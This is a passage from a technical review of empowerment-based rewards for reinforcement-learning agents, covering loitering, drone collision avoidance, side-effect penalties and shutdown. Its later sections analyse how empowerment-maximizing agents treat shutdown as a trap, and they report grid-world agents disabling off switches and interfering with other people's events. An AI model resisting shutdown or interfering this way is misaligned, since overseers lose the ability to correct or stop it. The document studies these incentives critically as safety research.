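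A designer could try to remove the incentive to loiter by rewarding changes in empowerment instead of empowerment itself. The bonus for a move from s to s′ would be β × [γE(s′) − E(s)], where γ is the discount factor. If the state that ends the episode counts as zero, the discounted bonuses over an episode add up to −βE(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same whatever the agent does, so the bonus no longer encourages loitering, but it also gives the agent no reason to prefer the wide tunnel.

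Loitering also happens in practice. In *Object Empowerment*, a doctoral thesis on tool use, Rasheed (2026) trained agents to move a can into a bin on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent loses 1 point per step until the can is in the bin, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. It can push the can there itself in 18 steps, or fetch a gripping tool first and finish in 15. The table shows how long agents with different bonuses took to learn the best solution, averaged over ten training runs each.

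| Bonus added to the task reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| None | 37,200 |
| Visiting rarely seen states | 17,692 |
| Rarely seen states and empowerment over the can | 13,514 |
| Empowerment over the whole world | 12,559 |
| Empowerment over the can alone | 11,494 |

A well-chosen empowerment bonus made learning about three times as fast. With a larger β, agents rewarded for empowerment over the whole world stayed near the tool and kept using it needlessly. Rasheed tested horizons from one to eight steps and found that longer horizons generally need a smaller β. The results also fit a simpler rule. In the next table, "top bonus" means β multiplied by the highest empowerment on the map.

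| Horizon | Highest empowerment (bits) | Best β | Top bonus at best β | β at which agents loitered | Top bonus when loitering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 8.0 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
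| 8 | 8.5 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

At every horizon, agents loitered when the top bonus came close to the step penalty of 1. An agent waiting in the best place then loses almost nothing per step, while going to the bin means crossing places with a smaller bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, losing 0.1 points per step forever adds up to a discounted loss of 10 points, compared with 14 for 15 steps at the full penalty. The maps show a single arrangement of tool and can, so the rule is only approximate, but a designer could still use it to estimate the largest workable β before training.

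Rasheed stopped these runs after 20,000 to 35,000 episodes, before even the agent without a bonus would typically have learned the task. Failure to learn the task in these runs is therefore weak evidence of loitering. The recorded paths are better evidence. With empowerment over the can alone, a one-step horizon and a large β, the agent went straight to the can and stayed beside it. With a six-step horizon, it first fetched the tool and then loitered with the can.

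### Rewarding the best moment of a path

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, keep an agent from loitering by rewarding the highest empowerment it reaches along its path. An agent that has visited a well-connected junction therefore keeps the bonus when it moves on. The researchers also reduce the bonus to zero by the middle of training.

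Garg and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks such as steering a four-legged robot through a maze and moving a cube with a robot arm. In five combinations of task and training data, agents with the bonus learned faster or performed better than the same agents without it, and in the others they did about as well. Rewarding the highest empowerment along the path suits exploration, which was the aim, but not safety. An agent that visits a high-empowerment junction and then walks into a pit gets the same bonus as one that visits the junction and stays out of the pit. A safety version could base the bonus on the lowest empowerment along the path instead, but they did not test this.

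Their measurements also show how a plain empowerment bonus can conflict with a task. When the robot arm lifts the cube, its estimated empowerment falls because it has to keep its gripper closed to hold the cube. Empowerment rises again as the arm lowers and releases the cube. A large empowerment bonus would therefore give a robot a reason to put down whatever it was carrying.

### A drone that can crash

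Daubt and Redder provide better evidence about safety, because a collision ends the episode for their agents. Their method, C-STEP, defines empowerment for machines that move continuously and without randomness:

E(x) = log V(x)

Here x is the machine's full state, including its speed, and V(x) is the volume of the region it can reach within a fixed time without hitting anything. This matches the earlier definition for deterministic worlds, with a volume in place of a number of end states. In the drone experiments, the program estimates V(x) in four steps:

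1. It simulates 150 possible paths from the drone's present state, each lasting one second.
2. It separates the paths that end in a collision from those that do not.
3. It draws the smallest convex shape around the reachable endpoints, and similar shapes around clusters of endpoints from the paths that collided.
4. It subtracts the volume of the second group of shapes from the volume of the first.

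The fixed time serves as the horizon. Daubt and Redder suggest setting it to the time the machine needs to stop from its maximum speed. If it is much longer, every simulated path may hit something, and if it is too short, the paths reveal little about what lies ahead. The printed algorithm appears to have an error, because its first shape encloses only the endpoints of collision-free paths, while the formula it is meant to compute starts from all endpoints. A program that followed the algorithm exactly could subtract part of the dangerous region twice.

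C-STEP multiplies the task reward by this measure:

r(x) = r_d(x) × log(c × V(x))

The task reward, r_d, is e raised to the power of minus the distance to the target, so it is 1 at the target and falls towards 0 further away. The designer chooses the safety coefficient c, and a smaller c makes the agent more cautious. For example, compare an open spot where the drone can reach 8 cubic metres with a tight spot where it can reach 3:

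| c | Multiplier in the open spot | Multiplier in the tight spot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.38 | 3.40 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

The task reward grows by a factor of about 2.7 for each metre closer to the target. With c at 0.5, the open spot therefore gives a higher reward even if it is a metre further away, but with c at 1 or 10 it does not. Because of the multiplication, open space three metres from the target is also worth only a twentieth of what it is worth at the target, so the safety signal is weakest at the start of a long trip.

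The first test resembled the double tunnel. A ball could take a short, narrow path or a longer, wide one. The agent trained on the task reward alone took the narrow path and had more collisions, while the agent trained with C-STEP took the wide one.

In the second test, a drone had to use a laser scanner to get past an obstacle whose width and position changed between episodes. Daubt and Redder tested each trained agent on 100 maps.

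| Agent | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle | Reduction in time within 30 cm of obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 82% | 6.56 s | – |
| C-STEP, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s | 19% |
| C-STEP, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s | 43% |
| C-STEP, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s | 53% |

The most cautious drone failed once instead of 18 times and took 16% longer. It also spent 86% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle, and the drone with c at 1 spent 73% less. The difference between 1 and 18 failures is too big to be due to an unlucky set of maps, although the difference between 11 and 18 could be chance. But the researchers tested only one agent per setting, and two training runs with identical settings can produce agents of quite different quality. They acknowledge that they did not run significance tests, fly a real drone or compare C-STEP with the best existing safety methods.

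The comparison agent was also weak. It had no penalty for collisions, and could learn to avoid them only because a collision ended the episode and cut off further reward. A designer worried about crashes would probably start by subtracting reward for each crash, or by adding reward for distance from the nearest wall. Both take much less computation than the volume of a reachable region. C-STEP made this drone safer, but without a test against these simpler methods, we can't say that empowerment was needed.

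The reward, log(c × V), is positive when V, the volume the drone can reach, is larger than 1/c. Daubt and Redder mistakenly write that a positive average reward after training means this volume is on average larger than c. With c at 0.5, a positive reward requires more than 2 cubic metres of reachable space, but the printed rule gives 0.5, so a safety margin based on it would be four times too small. With c at 10, the requirement is more than 0.1 cubic metres, but the printed rule gives 10. Even the corrected rule concerns an average, so the drone could still have almost no room at times.

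The reward is negative wherever V is below 1/c, which causes two problems. First, the reward there becomes more negative as the drone gets closer to the target, so the task reward pushes the drone away. Second, a collision ends the episode and so stops the negative rewards, which means a drone facing a long enough stretch of tight space would get more reward by crashing at once. The drone with c at 0.5 had a success rate of 99%, so it evidently avoided these problems on most of its maps. A smaller c or a more cramped building could cause them, so a designer can't keep making the drone safer by lowering c.

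### Joint objectives

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, put both aims into a single equation for the value of a state:

V(s) = max over π and q of E[α R(s, a) + β log (q(a | s′, s) / π(a | s)) + γ V(s′)]

Here π is the agent's policy, R is the task reward, and α and β are weights. The function q gives the probability that the agent took action a, given that state s′ followed. The logarithm is large when the action was hard to predict beforehand but is easy to identify afterwards. To solve the equation, the program repeatedly updates the values of all states. For each update, it adjusts q and π in turn until they stop changing, much as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Leibfried and colleagues proved that the optimal values are unique and that the procedure converges to them.

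The joint equation rewards the influence that the agent uses (effective empowerment), while an added bonus rewards the influence that it has (potential empowerment). At the edge of a trap, this difference can be fatal. In state 2 of the three-state world, one action keeps the agent in place and the other drops it into the trap for good. With no task reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the equation becomes

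V = log₂(1 + 2^(0.99V))

and the solution is about 4.9 bits. The corresponding policy takes the drop with a probability of 1/(1 + 2^(0.99V)), or about 3.3%, so on average the agent lasts about 30 steps. It takes the drop now and then because a choice carries information only if the agent sometimes chooses each alternative. An agent that received the state's potential empowerment as a reward would stay put forever. A task reward for staying out of the trap would make the drops rarer, but under this equation their probability never quite reaches zero.

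Leibfried and colleagues also tested a version that first learns empowerment values and then adds them to the task reward as a bonus. They compared both versions with three standard algorithms, DDPG, PPO and SAC, on simulated robots, with ten training runs each. Early in training, both versions learned faster on three pendulum tasks. The joint version also learned faster early on with a four-legged robot, and the bonus helped SAC with a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. By the end of training, the joint version had beaten DDPG and PPO on every task except the hopper, but neither version was consistently better than SAC, the strongest of the three at the time. The researchers note that the two objectives conflict if a task gives high rewards in states with low empowerment, as some tasks may.

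These experiments used empowerment as an aid to learning. They measured task scores and did not count falls or damage. The main graphs plot the best score an agent had reached so far, which cannot go down, but the researchers also published the ordinary scores.

### The task as a constraint

In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani calculate the largest mutual information the agent can obtain using only distributions of action sequences that are good enough for the task on average. A parameter μ sets how strongly the task counts. At μ = 0 the result is ordinary empowerment, and at a very high μ the agent takes the best route to its goal.

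The measure shows how much pursuing a goal reduces an agent's options. In a 9 by 9 grid with walls, average two-step empowerment was 1.93 bits when the agent had no goal, and it approached zero as the task requirement became stricter, because an agent that must follow the shortest path has few choices left. Empowerment fell most where the agent had to be precise, such as in the last few cells before the goal.

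An agent also loitered in a 12 by 12 grid with a tunnel on the shortest route to the goal, although the method was different. With μ at 0.03, the agent walked to the tunnel entrance and stopped. At 0.04 it stopped one cell inside, and at 0.17 it went through and reached the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the stopping as a kind of caution, in which the agent waits where it could also pursue another goal in case its orders change.

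They tested that idea in a larger grid. One agent took the shortest route, through a tunnel, and the other took a longer route around the tunnel, where it had more empowerment. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random place and both agents headed for it. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent with more empowerment did no worse after the change and perhaps slightly better. That is a small benefit, and the conditions were favourable. The new goal was equally likely to be anywhere, and according to the proof by Ji, Levine and colleagues, empowerment should help most in that kind of situation. The researchers also counted only the steps after the goal had moved, which leaves out the extra steps the detour would have taken if the goal had stayed where it was.

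In another experiment from the same paper, the agent sometimes accepted a known penalty to keep control of its movement. It could reach one goal through a cell with a penalty of 1.5 points instead of the usual 1, or another goal through cells where it slipped sideways, harmlessly, 20% of the time. The slippery route was best for the task. The agent took it with μ at 10.2 but chose the penalty with μ at 6.7. If the penalty stood for minor damage, such as a scratched door frame, the agent with the lower μ would have accepted the damage to avoid a harmless loss of control.

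### A proposed runtime filter

All of these methods influence the agent through its reward. A safety filter would instead check each action just before the agent carries it out. In *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Rifel (2025) proposes a filter that would use empowerment and related measures to penalize moves into states from which the agent is unlikely to recover. The paper is a study plan and gives only expected results.

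The first planned experiment uses a pendulum and compares empowerment with other measures, including explicit penalties near the limits of the pendulum's movement. In the second, a robot arm picks up and places objects in a workspace with forbidden zones. Rifel would vary the weight of the penalty and record collisions, recoveries, successful placements and training time. The penalty would be high early in training, when the agent is most likely to do damage, and lower later. Rifel expects a higher weight to make the robot safer but slower to learn.

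The forbidden zones would be a more revealing test than the tunnels. If a zone is empty, the arm has as much room inside it as anywhere else, so empowerment gives it no reason to stay out. However, the plan describes penalties within the reward rather than a filter that blocks actions.

A filter that blocked actions would prevent loitering, because the agent would get no reward for keeping options open. Daubt and Redder mention a related idea for future work, which is to train an agent only to maximize empowerment and use it in critical situations. Either system would need a rule for when to step in, and a simple minimum level of empowerment would be hard to set. A minimum above the empowerment in a narrow doorway would stop the robot from going through doors, while a lower one would let it into any trap that leaves it more empowerment than a doorway does.

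## Tests of damage to the surroundings, interference and shutdown

The drone trained with C-STEP kept its distance from obstacles because a crash would have ended its own flight. Its reward would have been the same for a concrete pillar as for a person standing still. An agent rewarded for keeping its own options open has a reason to avoid damaging its surroundings only where the damage would reduce those options. Researchers have tested how well this incentive protects other things, mostly in small grid worlds. They used measures closely related to empowerment rather than empowerment itself, so the results apply to empowerment only to the extent that the measures agree.

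### Penalizing empowerment

An early proposal for limiting side effects was to keep an agent's empowerment low. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argue that a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. A designer could discourage this by subtracting a multiple of the robot's empowerment from its task reward.

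The same paper explains that this would not quite work, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, not how much it changes them. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit. A bystander who writes down everything the agent does gives the agent the maximum empowerment, although nothing else has changed. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, object that the value also depends on how the designer encodes the actions. For example, with a separate switch for each house, the agent would have a million bits instead of one, but the worst possible blackout would be the same.

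The penalty can also cause the damage it is meant to prevent. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. If an intact vase adds one bit of empowerment, the penalty is β points per bit at every step, and the discount factor is 0.99, breaking the vase avoids a total penalty of about 100β points. The agent would avoid an even larger penalty by switching itself off, since that brings its empowerment to zero. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, suggest penalizing only the irreversible, "destructive" part of empowerment, but leave the details to future research.

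### Two objections to maximizing it

An agent that maximizes empowerment has the opposite incentive and tends to leave the vase intact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) accept in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this incentive would discourage irreversible side effects. Their first concern is interference, in which the agent stops events or other people's actions only because they would reduce its options.

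They illustrate interference with a conveyor-belt restaurant, where a dish of sushi moves towards a hungry customer who eats it at the end of the belt. Suppose the agent can observe the dish and has time to reach it. If it can leave the dish in any of seven places or let the customer have it, it has eight options, so the uneaten dish can add as much as 3 bits to its empowerment. The agent loses those bits when the customer eats, so it has an incentive to take the food away.

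In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later defined the incentive to interfere formally. An extra reward creates this incentive if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy collects more of the extra reward than a default policy such as doing nothing. Their smallest example has two states. The world moves from the first to the second unless the agent stops it, and never moves back. They used the example to analyse a different reward, but empowerment has the same problem. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment in the first state, because it can end up in either state, and none in the second. An empowerment maximizer would therefore block the change forever, even if the change were beneficial, such as a wound healing.

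A designer could try to prevent interference by penalizing the agent only when its empowerment falls below what it would have been by default. Krakovna and colleagues object that an equal gain can offset a loss. For example, an agent might take sushi off a conveyor belt and put a vase in its place, which then falls off the end and breaks. The agent loses its options with the vase but gains options with the sushi, which a customer would otherwise have eaten. If it could reach 16 states before and has exchanged 8 of them for 8 new ones, its empowerment is still 4 bits, so it receives no penalty for breaking the vase.

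### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to detect such exchanges. It compares the agent's current state, s, with a baseline state, s′, one destination at a time. For any two states x and y, let

Reach(x, y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

where π is a policy, N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor. Without discounting, this is the highest probability of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states in the world, of which there are |S|:

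d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(Reach(s′, y) − Reach(s, y), 0), summed over all states y

Taking the maximum with zero prevents gains in one place from cancelling losses in another. If the world in the vase and sushi example has 24 states, losing access to 8 of them gives an undiscounted penalty of one third. The agent receives its task reward minus β times this penalty. A large enough task reward can therefore justify breaking eggs for an omelette, but saving a few steps does not justify breaking a vase.

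Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so after any irreversible action it received the same maximum penalty, whether it had broken one vase or a hundred. The relative reachability penalty grows with the damage, but more and more slowly. In a room with ten vases, breaking one makes half of all states unreachable and gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the total to 0.75, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. Long-horizon empowerment has an advantage because it falls by one bit for every vase broken.

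### The choice of baseline

A starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent arrived. This penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause, such as a customer eating sushi, which gives it a reason to prevent them.

An inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would have eaten the dish anyway, so the agent has no reason to take it. But suppose the agent's task is to save a vase from falling off the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty while the vase is intact. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce this penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

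The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the last step only. Comparing against it penalizes each action once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue. By itself, this comparison misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes a broken vase too. Simulating some further steps of inaction from both the actual and baseline states, then comparing the results, reveals the delayed damage.

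Doing nothing is not always a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. An agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Results in small grid worlds

Ordinary learning agents do badly when their reward leaves out side effects. Leike and colleagues built a grid world in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 per step. A score hidden from the agent also subtracted 10 points if the box ended up in a corner. Two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to take the shorter route and push the box into the corner.

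Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in this world and three others. They trained agents for 10,000 episodes, with 20 random seeds per setting. The table gives the results for relative reachability with discounting.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on a belt | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Took the dish | Saved the vase | Spared the corner | Left the switch alone |
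| Inaction | Left the dish | Put the vase back to break | Spared the corner | Disabled the switch |
| Stepwise inaction | Left the dish | Saved the vase | Spared the corner | Not tested |

In the sushi world, the starting-state penalty made behaviour worse than no penalty, since an agent without one usually left the dish alone. In the box world, the older measure, which checks only for a way back, failed with every baseline. The agent can push the box back from the right, but then ends up on the other side of the box, so both routes make the starting state unreachable and carry the maximum penalty.

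The penalties probably look more reliable in these tests than they would in use. For each test, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer who didn't already know which behaviour was safe could not choose β this way.

Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with attainable utility, which is how much reward the agent could collect if it had some other goal. Their method gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, often random ones, and penalizes any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

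penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The method divides the expression above by the total of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts it from the task reward. The vertical bars make gains count as well as losses, whereas the basic form of relative reachability counts only losses.

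With 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67, the full method passed all five tests. Its agent did not wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. Five auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects in some settings, which suggests that damage reduces the agent's ability to achieve many different goals. With λ above 1, the agent never went to its main goal, because reaching it ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, for a negative net reward of 1 − λ.

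### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) derived a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent receives an extra reward for being able to complete an unknown future task, which is to reach a randomly chosen state. Without discounting, if all states are equally likely to be the target, this reward is proportional to the number of states the agent can still reach. In a deterministic world where the agent can wait, empowerment with a long enough horizon is the logarithm of that number, so the two measures rank states the same way.

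The basic future-task reward is therefore the best stand-in for empowerment among these measures. The researchers also tested a version with an inaction baseline, which gives credit only for tasks the agent could have completed by default. They proved that this version removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds. They compared both versions with a reversibility reward, which counts only the ability to return to the start.

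The next table shows the average number of interferences per episode in the sushi world and the average number of side effects per episode in the others. In this vase world, the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal instead of on a belt. In the two coin worlds, the agent collects two or three coins with the same number of boxes in the way. "Exact" agents worked out the future tasks from a table of states, while "learned" agents used a neural network to estimate which states they could reach.

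| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility agent failed in the coin worlds because a coin disappears when the agent collects it, which can't be undone. After that, the agent had no reversibility left to preserve and pushed the boxes against the walls. The future-task agent could still lose other options, so it went around the boxes.

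These results suggest that an agent maximizing long-horizon empowerment would spare boxes and vases that it could observe and move, but would also take the sushi. The prediction is less certain for the sushi world, where the belt keeps moving even if the agent waits. The experiments also used discounting, and a logarithm trades off differently against a task reward.

Relying on estimates made the learned agents worse at avoiding side effects. In the world with three coins, the exact method ran out of memory, and the learned agent still caused about one side effect per episode. The researchers chose β more realistically than in the 2018 tests. They used the largest value that let exact agents earn the full task reward and learned agents earn at least 90% of it, which a designer can check without knowing what the side effects are.

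The 2020 paper also recommended replacing the stepwise baseline with a baseline of inaction from the start. Suppose an agent opens its front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The stepwise baseline penalizes opening the door, because the vase would then break. But once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Inaction from the start gives it a reason, because the vase would have stayed intact if the agent had never opened the door. However, this baseline brings back the offsetting problem, which Krakovna and colleagues propose handling through the task reward, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the rescued vase stays intact.

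### Larger worlds

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced SafeLife, a test environment in the form of a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The paper concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied attainable utility to SafeLife.

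Their agents earned points for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and green cells did not affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects as the difference between the final pattern of green cells and the pattern that would have developed without the agent. They used a single goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, instead of many random goals. The table compares the results with PPO trained on the task reward alone.

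| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Penalizing every difference from the starting state protected the green cells better on the second and fourth tasks, where little changed on its own. On the third task, an agent with that penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. This fits the grid-world finding that the starting state is a poor baseline in a changing world.

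The improvement is real, but the agents still did considerable damage, and the researchers tested them in the worlds where they had trained. The penalty also needed a suitable weight. At five times the usual final weight the agents became more cautious, and at higher weights they stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts the weight automatically to keep the rate of harm near a chosen target.

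### Shutdown as a trap

For an empowerment maximizer, permanent shutdown is a trap like the sealed cell, and even the possibility of shutdown lowers its empowerment. If there is a 50% chance that someone will switch the agent off within the next five steps, whatever it does, its five-step empowerment on an open grid falls from 5.93 bits to 2.97. This is because half the time its actions have no effect on the result, and disabling the switch would reverse the whole loss.

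Researchers disagree about how often agents with ordinary goals would resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues' proofs about POWER suggest that many would. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that the argument depends on representing shutdown as a single state that the agent never leaves. It also objects that the argument's defenders have not shown how avoiding shutdown would lead to people losing power. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that an agent may have several goals, and that some, such as respecting people's preferences, could outweigh staying on.

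These doubts are less reassuring for an empowerment maximizer, which is rewarded directly for staying on. Some supporters see this as an advantage. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* proposes empowerment as a way to quantify a robot's self-preservation. In it, Salge and Polani (2017) also call the kill switch crude and often undesirable, for example when stopping a robot that is carrying out a vital function would harm someone. That is a good reason to give such a robot a safe way to stop, but not to let it decide whether to stop.

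Whether an agent resists interruption also depends on how it learns. In another of the grid worlds by Leike and colleagues, the path to the goal crossed a cell that had a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent could take a detour to press a button that disabled the freezing. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. Rainbow estimates the value of the best available actions even when something overrides its choices, as long as it records the action actually taken. An empowerment agent would similarly ignore an off switch if its world model left out the switch, but it would then also fail to predict when it was about to stop.

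### Small weights and short horizons

Giving empowerment only a small weight in the agent's reward, or using a short horizon, might limit the danger. Suppose the agent receives β points per bit of empowerment at every step, and would lose 4 points of task reward by disabling its switch. If it has E bits at each step, a permanent shutdown would make it lose βE/(1 − γ) points in bonuses. The table shows the largest β at which it would accept shutdown, ignoring any task reward it would also lose by being shut down.

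| Discount factor γ | Five-step empowerment (5.93 bits) | One-step empowerment (2.32 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0067 | 0.017 |
| 0.996 | 0.0027 | 0.0069 |
| 0.999 | 0.0007 | 0.0017 |

A small enough weight β keeps the agent from disabling its off switch, but the weight must be smaller if the agent plans further ahead or finds ways to disable the switch that give up less reward. The same weight sets how hard the agent tries to avoid traps. The agent loses exactly as much by falling into a sealed pit as by being shut down, βE/(1 − γ), so no choice of β gives it a stronger incentive to avoid the pit than to avoid shutdown. If it would not give up 4 points to stay on, it would not give up 4 points to avoid the pit either.

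Shortening the horizon from five steps to one makes the acceptable weight only about 2.6 times larger. The horizon affects how many bits the agent counts at each step, but a reinforcement learner still adds up the bonuses over its whole future. A short horizon makes more difference to an agent that looks only one action ahead, since it will not notice a shutdown planned for later or a distant trap.

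Turner and colleagues found similar trade-offs in *Conservative Agency*, though they tested a penalty on change, not an empowerment bonus. With a small λ, the agent began to push the crate into the corner again. With a low discount factor, which shortens the auxiliary goals' time horizon, the penalty became large for almost every movement.

### Baselines that make shutdown acceptable

An inaction baseline can distinguish walking into a pit from accepting shutdown, which a weight cannot do. An agent that walks into a pit loses options it would have kept by doing nothing. But if someone is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leads to shutdown, so the agent loses no options relative to the baseline by accepting it.

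Removing the penalty for accepting shutdown is not enough, because the agent can still earn more task reward by resisting. The penalty must also discourage resistance. An agent that disables its off switch has more options than it would have had by default, so a penalty that counts only lost options does not apply. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues with an inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but left it alone under versions that also counted gains. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with their stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a stepwise baseline and counts only negative changes, so its penalty would not discourage an agent from resisting shutdown.

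With attainable utility and a starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone in Krakovna and colleagues' tests but disabled it in Turner and colleagues' tests. The choice of penalty weight may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight weights for each test. Turner and colleagues used 0.67, and report that the agent left the switch alone only when the weight was above 1, but at those weights it also stopped reaching ordinary goals.

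Counting gains works only if the penalty covers enough future steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its switch. After waiting one step, it can still disable the switch, so a one-step comparison gives a difference of only 1 point. A comparison that extends to the shutdown itself gives a difference of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points with a discount factor γ of 0.996. The model-free version of attainable utility made only the one-step comparison and failed this test.

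A designer could apply the same idea to empowerment by penalizing the absolute difference between the agent's empowerment and what it would have had by default. On the open grid, disabling the switch just before a certain shutdown would then incur a penalty on 5.93 bits. None of these studies tested such a penalty, and it would still not penalize the agent for exchanging the vase for sushi. It would also discourage the best-known successes of empowerment. When lava is spreading towards the agent, doing nothing leads to zero empowerment, so the penalty would treat building a dam as an unwanted gain, just as it would disabling a switch. Krakovna and colleagues note more generally that penalizing gains can stop an agent from making useful changes.

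An agent cannot distinguish a person with an off switch from advancing lava by counting its options alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that is unsure what its goal should be and treats a person's decision to press the switch as evidence about that goal. The robot has a reason to keep the switch working because the person may know that its plan is bad. An agent that only maximizes empowerment has no such uncertainty, so the person's decision gives it no evidence about what it should do.

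In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) protects the off switch directly. He considers a class of worlds in which an agent can switch itself off, tamper with its own reward, and reach harmful states that the reward wrongly counts as good. He proves that no single reward can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction across this class. The criteria include shutting down when asked, not preventing shutdown, and not seeking it. Adding an empowerment bonus to a task reward still produces a single reward, so the result also applies to that combination.

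Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deference to people, an unchanged probability that the off switch works, truthfulness, a version of attainable utility, and the task. He proves that in a game with one round, an agent following the best policy always waits for the person's decision and leaves the switch alone. The designer has to tell the agent what the switch is and when it counts as working, but the agent then doesn't have to work out from its own options whether shutdown is a trap.

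## Experiments that protect a person's options instead of the agent's

In this version of the proposal, a robot or software assistant tries to keep a person's empowerment high instead of its own, so it has less reason to treat its own shutdown as a trap. The agent's own condition counts only if it affects the person. For example, a delivery robot whose battery is about to fail in a doorway has a reason to roll out of the way first, because it would otherwise block the person from the next room, but it has no reason to save itself.

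*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* proposes one measure for each of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Salge and Polani use human empowerment for protection, transfer empowerment for obedience, and the robot's own empowerment for self-preservation. Transfer empowerment is the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors.

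In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets the person past, and low when the robot is right beside the person and in the way. In another simulation, the robot switches off whenever a person comes too close. Its own empowerment then falls to zero, which gives it a reason to keep away from people. Transfer empowerment is slightly higher around the edge of the shutoff zone, because the person can decide there whether the robot keeps running. A designer who adds the measures together therefore has to decide how to weight them.

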